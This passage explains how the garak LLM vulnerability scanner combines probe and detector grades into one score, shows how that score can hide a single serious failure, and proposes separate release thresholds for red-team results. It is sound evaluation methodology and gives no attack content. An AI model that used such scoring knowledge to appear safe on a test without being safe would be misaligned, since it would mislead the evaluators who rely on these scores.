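Three-paragraph reports are hard to compare across 20 products, and a company that tests every new version needs to notice quickly when one gets worse. garak offers a single score from 1.0 to 5.0 so that users can compare different systems, or the same system at different times.

garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* explains how it works. Each combination of probe and detector gets one grade from 1 to 5 for its pass rate and another for how that rate compares with other models. The lower grade counts. garak then takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each of its two most important tiers of probes, gives the first tier twice the weight of the second, and averages them.

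The harmonic mean gives extra weight to low grades, but it can still hide a serious failure. Suppose one target has nine first-tier grades of 5 and one of 1, and only 5s in the second tier. Its first-tier mean is 3.6, and its final score is 4.0. A target with a grade of 4 in every test also gets 4.0, even though it has no serious weakness in any test and the first target may fail badly on one kind of attack. garak's ordinary report would show the difference, because by default it gives each group of tests the lowest grade of any test in it.

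garak's developers warn that relying on the single score instead of the full report is a security risk. They also expect scores to change between versions, usually for the worse, so users should compare only scores from the same version and settings. garak prints a checksum to help them do this. Within those limits, the score is useful for spotting a sudden change.

The number of findings is no better as a single score. Help Net Security gives the example of a dashboard with 232 critical findings, which looks thorough but doesn't show which are real or which matter for the product.

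Nguyen and colleagues argue against combining compliance, harm, attack cost and sensitivity to settings into one indicator, because a reader can no longer tell which of them changed. Clean results are even harder to combine, because averaging a statement about a list, a failure rate and a change in odds has no clear meaning.

A company can still use the three results to make a single decision by setting a separate requirement for each. For example, it could release a model only if human review has confirmed no failures in the enumeration, the upper bound from the random sample is below 0.2%, and failed campaigns have cut the odds of each of the most serious behaviours by at least a factor of 10. The model in the template would meet the first two requirements, but it would not meet the third until larger control tests showed that the factor was at least 10.
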